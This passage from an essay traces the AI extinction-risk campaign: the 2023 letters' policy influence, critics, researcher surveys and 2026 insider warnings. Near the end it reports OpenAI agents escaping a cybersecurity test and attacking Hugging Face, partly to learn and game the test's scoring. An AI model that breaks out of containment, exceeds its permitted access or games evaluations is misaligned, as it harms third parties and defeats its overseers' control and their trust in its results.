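Some of the influence is documented, because politicians quoted the CAIS sentence word for word. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech the week before his summit. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the existential risk center at Cambridge, remarks in *Big bang, low bar* on how surprising it was that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

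Those who took part give the letters some of the credit. MIRI called the CAIS sentence and the public statements by Hinton and Bengio pivotal. It also reported that Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. That shows the article was widely seen, but not all of the attention was respectful. People laughed when a reporter read from it at a White House briefing on March 30.

By the end of the year, officials were showing more interest in the risk of AI catastrophe. The Senate devoted one of its AI Insight Forums, private meetings at which senators heard from experts, to doomsday scenarios. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The topic made the question less surprising, but in January Bourgon would not have predicted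 such interest from the Senate.

The timing of events is a reason not to give the letters too much credit. Sunak met the company heads and discussed existential threats with them six days before CAIS published its statement. The British taskforce came even earlier, and the EU had been drafting its AI Act since 2021. Bruce Reed, the aide who oversaw AI policy for Biden, told the Associated Press that AI-generated images and voices had impressed and alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries.

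The executive order included several policies that FLI had asked for, such as reports on large training runs and work on watermarks, but others had proposed them too, including some of FLI's fiercest critics. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT got politicians to pay attention to AI, and the letters then gave one particular fear about it respectable signatories and a quotable sentence. There would probably still have been an executive order without the letters. A summit devoted mainly to the most advanced models seems less likely without them, or at least without the people behind them.

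### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Open Philanthropy had given Horizon its first $2.9 million.

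A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, found staff with such funding in all three Senate offices that Schumer had asked to look into AI. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

The critics also argued that the fellows' priorities suited large AI companies. The New American, a partisan magazine that retold the story, quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji's objection to a licensing system, an idea then popular among safety advocates. She said that only a few companies could afford to comply, so licenses would entrench existing monopolies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organization and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

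Outside funding for congressional fellows is legal, but a senator's constituents would want to know that a foundation with close ties to AI companies had paid for the aide who briefs her on those companies. The reporting established where the fellows worked and who paid them, but its evidence of what they changed was much weaker, because it relied on critics' impressions. Congress never passed a licensing law. Still, the fellowships make it harder to credit the letters alone for influencing officials in 2023, because some of the officials who read the letters had advisers who already agreed with them.

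### The accelerationists

The letters' success also helped create the organized opposition that Yudkowsky had hoped, in 1999, to avoid. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as a half-joking online movement whose name mocks effective altruism. Its best-known ally was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States, which drew support from sincere "Baptists" and from "bootleggers" who expected to profit from it. He cast safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Raji, who agrees with him on little else, had a similar worry about licenses. In a manifesto that October, Andreessen argued that AI could save lives and that letting people die by slowing it down was "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas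 he opposed.

If advanced AI prevented half of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a six-month pause would lead to 15 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. But Yudkowsky thought it might take 30 years to make superhuman AI safe, and on the same assumptions a 30-year ban would have to lower the chance by more than 11 points. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 1% could therefore support FLI's pause but should reject Yudkowsky's ban.

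Many accelerationists would reject even the short pause because they doubt it would lower the risk at all. They argue that engineers learn to make machines safe by building them and watching them fail, and that a pause would stop that learning. Yudkowsky answers that people may not survive their first failure with a machine far more capable than they are. This disagreement matters more than the death toll, and no survey or open letter can resolve it.

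In July 2024 Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump, and the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The complaint about "Leftwing ideas" fits the order's sections on discrimination better than its reporting rule for giant models. Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent version of that rule.

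At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. For the third, in Paris in February 2025, the hosts replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the title. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Political support for safety had weakened, but the institutions that came out of Bletchley have so far continued their work. The British institute kept its staff and went on testing new models, and Bengio's group published its first full report.

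### The reply from AI ethics

AI ethics critics opposed the letters for almost the opposite reason. The pause letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned that language models produce fluent text without understanding it, reproduce the prejudices in their training data, and mislead readers into imagining a mind behind the words. Three days after FLI released the letter, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a reply through Gebru's organization, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

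DAIR (2023) agreed with some of FLI's proposals, a few of which its writers had made first, but accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". It argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". It listed harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. It called for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and for artists, gig workers, migrants and content moderators to have a say alongside executives and professors.

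The four critics overstated their case when they claimed that FLI had addressed none of these harms. FLI had asked about propaganda and jobs, proposed watermarks and liability, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the critics quoted with approval. But it had overlooked the workers and the data. The two groups agreed enough about transparency and corporate power to write a joint letter, but they didn't write one because they disagreed deeply about the nature of AI and the critics distrusted FLI's philosophy.

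Gebru and Émile Torres set out that distrust at length in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a set of overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity. On DAIR's page introducing their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the prejudices of twentieth-century eugenics survived in these movements, and that companies now use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety if its purpose is undefined, so researchers should build tools for specific tasks instead.

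Ozy Brennan's reply in the magazine Asterisk, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and questions whether the label explains anything. The label predicts little about policy, since it would cover both Andreessen and the present-day Yudkowsky. The historical claim is better supported, because Yudkowsky's 1999 plan was a transhumanist document and several of the movement's founders and donors came from the same circles. But dubious origins don't make a concern wrong. The engineering argument does not depend on the history, and it leads to a conclusion close to MIRI's, that companies should not be building AGI.

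Staff at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, make the more practical complaint that warnings about extinction advertise AI as all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to whether development should go faster or slower. The founding of OpenAI supports the first claim, but the staff give no comparable evidence that warnings have led more people to use AI.

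### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* made a simpler objection, which reached more readers than any other. They urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Big bang, low bar*, which is partly a reply to them, Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study the risk, but it does not answer the editors' point about attention. If people's attention is limited, a remote danger can crowd out a present one even when both are real.

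Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. Between February and June 2024, the two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second study. They randomly assigned each person to read five news items about catastrophic risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

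Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the editors were right, people who had just read about extinction would rate present harms lower than people who had read nothing.

| Effect of reading about catastrophe, compared with reading nothing | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
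| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The items made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make anyone less worried about present harms. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

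The −0.42 in the second study is the only result that points toward distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. They repeated the measurement in the third and largest study, where each person rated several harms instead of one, and the effect disappeared. Chance is therefore the likelier explanation, though a small effect is still possible.

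A participant can also give both dangers a high rating, but a legislator with one afternoon for a hearing, or an editor with one front page, has to choose between them. Hoes herself said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that future risks distract individuals from present ones. It leaves open the effect on political agendas, research funding and the choice of experts, where other scholars have argued that a focus on the future makes documented harms less visible.

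The events of autumn 2023 offer some mixed evidence about institutions. More than 100 unions, charities and other groups complained to Sunak that the Bletchley summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting. But Biden's order, issued the same week, dealt at length with discrimination and workers' rights. Harris argued in her London speech that an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm faces an existential threat.

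Britain has the clearest example of an institution that stopped working on present harms. When the government renamed its AI institute in 2025, it announced that the staff would concentrate on serious security risks and would not work on bias. The critics had feared this outcome, but talk of extinction may have had little to do with it. Ministers made the change just after Trump returned to office, when American officials were attacking work on bias as political.

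## How far AI researchers' views have changed, from the 2016 survey to the letters of 2026

The letters of 2023 recorded only the views of people who signed them. Surveys also reach some of the researchers who disagreed or never answered the email asking them to sign. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a small research project that Katja Grace leads and that MIRI housed for several years. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's fourth survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so they predate the alarming events of that summer.

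### Four surveys in eight years

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Share who want more priority for safety research | about half | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Median year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

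AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier surveys, but the invitation lists changed more. The project invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and authors from six conferences and journals from 2023 onward, so the last two surveys are the easiest to compare.

Respondents to the 2016 survey assigned probabilities to five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome but had no direct question about it. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, and was still 5% in 2022 and 2023.

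From 2022 the project also asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the average rose only from 16.2%, the figure Kestin and Soares cite for 2023, to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median is usually 5% or 10% and can move from one to the other when a fairly small group changes its answers. AI Impacts reported at the time that between a third and a half of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one of the four questions of this kind already had a median of 10% in 2023.

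Advocates use these numbers as an argument. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the median view among surveyed researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development went on. His claim is slightly stronger than the survey result, because the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but no longer hold power.

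The large rise in support for safety research came early. About half of the respondents in 2016 wanted society to give it more priority, and since 2022 the share has stayed around 70%. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), based on a separate survey in autumn 2019, suggests that much of the rise had happened by then. The survey went to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and a strong majority of the 524 who replied wanted safety to have more priority, three years before ChatGPT. But AI Impacts defines safety research broadly enough to include work on making models easier to interpret, so a researcher can want more of it without believing that AI could kill everyone.

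The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey, reports that 34% would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. The share who preferred "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. When the project asked about scenarios over the next 30 years, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

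### Converts or newcomers?

None of this shows that individual researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, from a field that was growing quickly. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 established researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that 4,000 newcomers join them, 55% of whom do the same. The share in the whole field rises from 40% to 52%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Students who took up AI after reading Bostrom or trying ChatGPT may well view the risk differently from people who entered the field in 2005.

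The answers may also overrepresent people with strong views, since in 2024 the project emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey might have been biased toward alarm. For example, if 40% of the people on the list would answer 10% or more, and they were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up half of the replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a different possible bias, toward researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

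AI Impacts checked who took part and found in 2023 that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes a skew by traits such as age or seniority less likely, but nobody can compare the fears of people who replied with those of people who didn't. In its FAQ, the project also defends the result by noting that four differently worded questions gave similar answers. That is good evidence that the result isn't a fluke of wording, but it could still be skewed by who chose to reply.

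Wording also strongly affects answers elsewhere in the same surveys. In 2024, respondents asked when machines would outdo people at every task gave a median date of 2042, while those asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team is not sure why the answers differ by 56 years. Respondents' views on extinction may be no firmer than their views on these dates.

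Recruitment by the safety movement cannot explain much of the trend by itself. Even if all of the roughly 350 MATS alumni who work on safety had been on the 2024 mailing list, they would have made up less than 2% of it. Their share of the replies could be several times higher if they were more likely to respond, but it would still be less than half.

It may matter more that, as Portfolio notes, the surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the project finds people to survey. The surveys therefore mainly describe academic AI and provide little evidence about the firms where the open revolt of 2026 took place.

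### The 3 per cent

A survey from the summer of 2024 seems to point the other way. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analyzed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, 11% malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

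The team, at University College London, criticizes AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and asking them for probabilities. They argue that this hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are, and conclude that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology. Of their respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

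Both surveys can be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. There is a similar gap among the British and American public, where far more people agree with a sentence about extinction than think of AI unprompted. The 3% also understates concern about extinction, because each person could name only one main worry, and no worry got more than 11%. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a plague would probably have been counted under malicious use.

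Even so, the result weakens the case that advocates build on the 10% median. A researcher who sincerely believed that her field had a one in ten chance of ending human civilization would probably name that as her main worry. Most respondents who gave such a number seem either not to have taken it seriously or to have been guessing about something they rarely consider.

Other surveys also found that researchers had mixed feelings. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 21% were simply positive. Few respondents to the London survey put extinction first, but many were still cautious. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

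### Do researchers know the argument?

Muehlhauser had complained in 2013 that AI researchers dismissed the risk without having read about it. In early 2022 Vael Gates, a researcher in the safety movement, looked into this by asking about 100 AI experts in interviews what they thought of the standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk. Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophy, roughly as Steinhardt had told MIRI nine years earlier.

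Field (2025) also used the interviews to write the questions for a later survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, and turned the most common into nine statements. He then emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

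| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (1 to 5) | Academics (1 to 5) | Industry (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

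Field puts the share who agreed with the first statement at 78% in his summary and 77% in his results. An advocate would quote that figure, but 43% of respondents thought the risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views. These people seem to think that catastrophic risk is a proper subject for researchers and that others exaggerate it, which is a reasonable combination.

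The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that somebody could always switch it off, and that the risks were overstated. People who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. The two clusters also tended to differ in how soon they wanted AGI.

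Many had never studied the movement's ideas. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. This is the term for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and stay switched on. People who knew such terms were less likely to accept the tool view. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

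Field suggests that skeptics may be more unfamiliar with the research than opposed to it. If so, explaining the research more would help advocates. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the sample included safety researchers, whom Field had met through a fellowship and who know the vocabulary from their work. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

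Field tested whether explaining the risks would raise respondents' concern. He randomly gave each respondent one of four readings: an extract by Stuart Russell on alignment, a warning from 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of near-future AI by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the three warnings did not clearly raise it more than the *Wired* article did. Respondents found Russell the most convincing. One skeptic complained of authors who "extrapolate naively from a graph".

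Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading would also be unlikely to overturn a view formed over a career. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the right article will convert researchers immediately, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a year in a reading group.

### The insiders speak out

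The most striking evidence in 2026 that views had changed was the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed when it launched. CAIS's one-sentence statement had about 350 signatories when it launched in 2023, and few of them stood to lose money if governments acted on it.

On September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so his job was to make AI more powerful rather than to work on safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that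 those who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over.

Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he works on alignment, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's workshops and co-written *Concrete Problems*, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

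Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior, then released filmed interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (also quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

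Palisade is open about how it found these people. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Palisade went through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

### The mainstream, or a recruited minority?

Several of the most outspoken researchers came from the movement. Christiano had been close to it for more than a decade, Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Nanda had come to it through Yudkowsky's fan fiction and 80,000 Hours. Their warnings that AI could kill everyone show that the movement succeeded in placing believers inside the companies, but they are poor evidence that it persuaded skeptics.

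The letter is harder to explain in this way. About 350 MATS alumni work in safety, many of them outside the companies, so the fellowship can have supplied only a minority of the letter's more than 1,100 signatures. Pachocki and Coxon also built the models. But "employees" includes people who are not researchers, and it is unclear how much courage it took to sign. By September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman had agreed with him.

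People who join these companies are also unusual in that most already believe AGI is possible and perhaps close. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, thinks talk of doom helps the companies hire. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He offers no figures, but OpenAI's founding is an example of what he describes. If he is right, some of the staff who now warn about extinction took the job partly because they already believed in the risk.

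Unlike the academics in the surveys, the insiders work with models that nobody outside has seen, so they may be both the best informed and the least representative people in the field. In a smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. Twenty named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep their best systems for such work to themselves. If that happens, the gap between what insiders and other researchers know will widen.

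A small poll taken after the resignations gives some indication of views in the wider field. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) took this as a sign that concern had spread beyond a small group of campaigners.

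More than half of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow or pause, compared with 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. The difference is too big to be due only to chance in a small sample. However, Cybernews asked about the most advanced models and AI Impacts about AI in general, and people may have answered the Cybernews survey because AI was in the news. The Cybernews respondents' estimates of the danger were no higher. Just over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, compared with 51% who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment that high in 2024. If researchers' views have really changed, the change may be in what they want done about the risk rather than in how large they think it is.

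The researchers' most common worry was still malicious use by people, which 38% named as the main danger of the next decade. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### The scientific dissenters

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years before leaving, remains the most prominent researcher to reject the extinction argument. He has put the risk at under 1%. He has long held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have no good model of the physical world. He considers a takeover by such machines a fantasy and thinks the danger is that a few companies will control the systems through which everyone gets information. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" worries him most.

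More researchers agree with LeCun's second point than the headlines of 2026 suggest. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that authoritarian governments would use AI to control their people, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Someone could fear both dangers, and a company that held the only superintelligence would be alarming for either reason. The two concerns conflict mainly over policy, since strict licenses or a ban on open models might reduce one risk and increase the other.

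Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, shares LeCun's doubts about language models. He argues that they still fail in unfamiliar situations and that companies oversell them. Unlike LeCun, he signed FLI's pause letter in 2023 and wants strict regulation, because unreliable systems can do harm long before anybody builds AGI. Advocates who treat him as an opponent because they disagree with his forecasts lose an ally on policy.

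Until recently, many researchers shared their doubts about the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the AAAI in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In March 2025 the news agency AFP found many researchers who regarded the companies' predictions as marketing (The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025)). The majority seems to have shrunk, since about 52% of respondents in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and 22% thought it already existed.

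The need for a breakthrough offers limited reassurance. If LeCun or somebody else finds a better method, researchers will still have to align the resulting machine, and they may have less practice with that kind. The argument about language models bears on when the danger could arrive. LeCun's stronger claim is that engineers will be able to build in safe goals as they go, but AAAI members were not asked about that.

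### Was it argument or progress?

Selman credited the change of mood before 2014 to progress in machine perception. Researchers' growing concern since then could also be due to advances in AI, in which case the advocates would have made little difference whatever they said.

The surveys allow a rough test of whether AI progress or the open letters changed researchers' views. AI Impacts questioned researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the publication of the two big open letters. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median date for machines that outdo people at every task moved 13 years closer. The median chance of extinction stayed at 5%. So progress quickly changed what researchers thought about timing, but neither progress nor the letters immediately changed how dangerous the typical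 respondent thought AI would be. The median chance of extinction rose to 10% over the following 14 months, when the models kept improving but there was no comparable letter. Progress is therefore the more likely explanation, though the arguments of 2023 could also have taken time to change researchers' minds.

The progress theory explains the earlier rise in support for safety research less well. Much of that rise came between 2016 and 2019, before most researchers had seen a language model that could hold a conversation. In those years, *Concrete Problems* and the first grants gave researchers a respectable version of the subject. Researchers also kept finding that image classifiers were easy to fool and that algorithms treated groups of people unfairly, and either finding was a good reason to want safer systems.

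There is a strong case that events did more than persuasion to change views in 2026. The advocates had been making the same argument for two decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares had put it in a widely publicized book only a year before. Yet for most of the previous two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the debate, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr. Then in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it.

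Coxon admitted after he resigned that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. The attack was at least a specific case of AI systems breaking out of their makers' control to get a better score. But the researchers who found it most ominous already had a theory of what to look for. Bostrom and Russell had described in 2014 how an AI might break rules because doing so helps it reach a harmless-sounding goal. Someone who had never come across the idea could see the incident as a badly secured test, and Guerrero-Saade was still calling the doomsday arguments science fiction two months later.

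The most visible change that September was how openly insiders spoke. Coxon said that his colleagues already believed AI could kill everyone and that their companies played down the power of what they were building. Hubinger's reply confirmed that they held this belief. Arguments and recruiting had probably persuaded people like them years earlier, and the summer's events gave them a reason to say so in public. Researchers outside the companies are far more numerous, but nobody has asked the same group of them the same questions before and after those events.

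## 2024 to 2026: Campaigns aimed at the general public

In 2024, MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It wrote in its communications strategy for that year that it did not expect to convince a supermajority of the people officials recognize as AI experts, and did not think it had to in order to achieve this. In 2013, by contrast, it had cut back public outreach to work on mathematics that academics might respect.

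By the end of 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky had too little hope in MIRI's main research program to keep focusing on it. A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. They concluded that nobody would solve alignment in time unless governments stopped the AI companies first. MIRI thought political efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but still more likely to work than any other plan it knew of.

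### Blunt on purpose

MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. Since some of them could not judge technical claims themselves, it also hoped to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. It wanted public support because elected officials like to please voters. It also put some effort into reaching technical readers, partly because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

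MIRI's communications manager rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and to protect the group's credibility by not sounding strange. She wrote that many other groups were already being careful, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought that audiences can tell when someone is managing them. Her main argument was that legislators bargain, so a modest request ends up as an even weaker law. MIRI believed legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". In the meantime, it asked governments to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they later decide to.

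MIRI left organizing protests and building demos of frightening AI to others, though some of its staff attend protests. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already stretched. It still hopes that people will eventually build superintelligence, once they know how to do it safely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that MIRI and its more moderate allies each sincerely believe their own message and also think it is better public relations. The moderates want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, tested phrases. Both views of public relations are convenient for the people who hold them, so neither deserves much trust without a test.

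The decision about experts is the riskiest part of the strategy. A legislator who hears that everyone will die is likely to ask a scientist whether it's true. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10%. That may be enough to justify a halt, so MIRI doesn't need experts to share its near-certainty, but it does need most of them not to call the idea absurd. One MIRI staff member opposed the change of strategy on roughly these grounds, arguing that the group would achieve more in the next few years with technical research that persuaded government scientists, regulators and AI companies than with philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

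### A bestseller

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. A company adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as the company wants, but it doesn't understand what those numbers do, so it can't be sure what goals the system has. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book's website has their draft of a treaty to prevent this.

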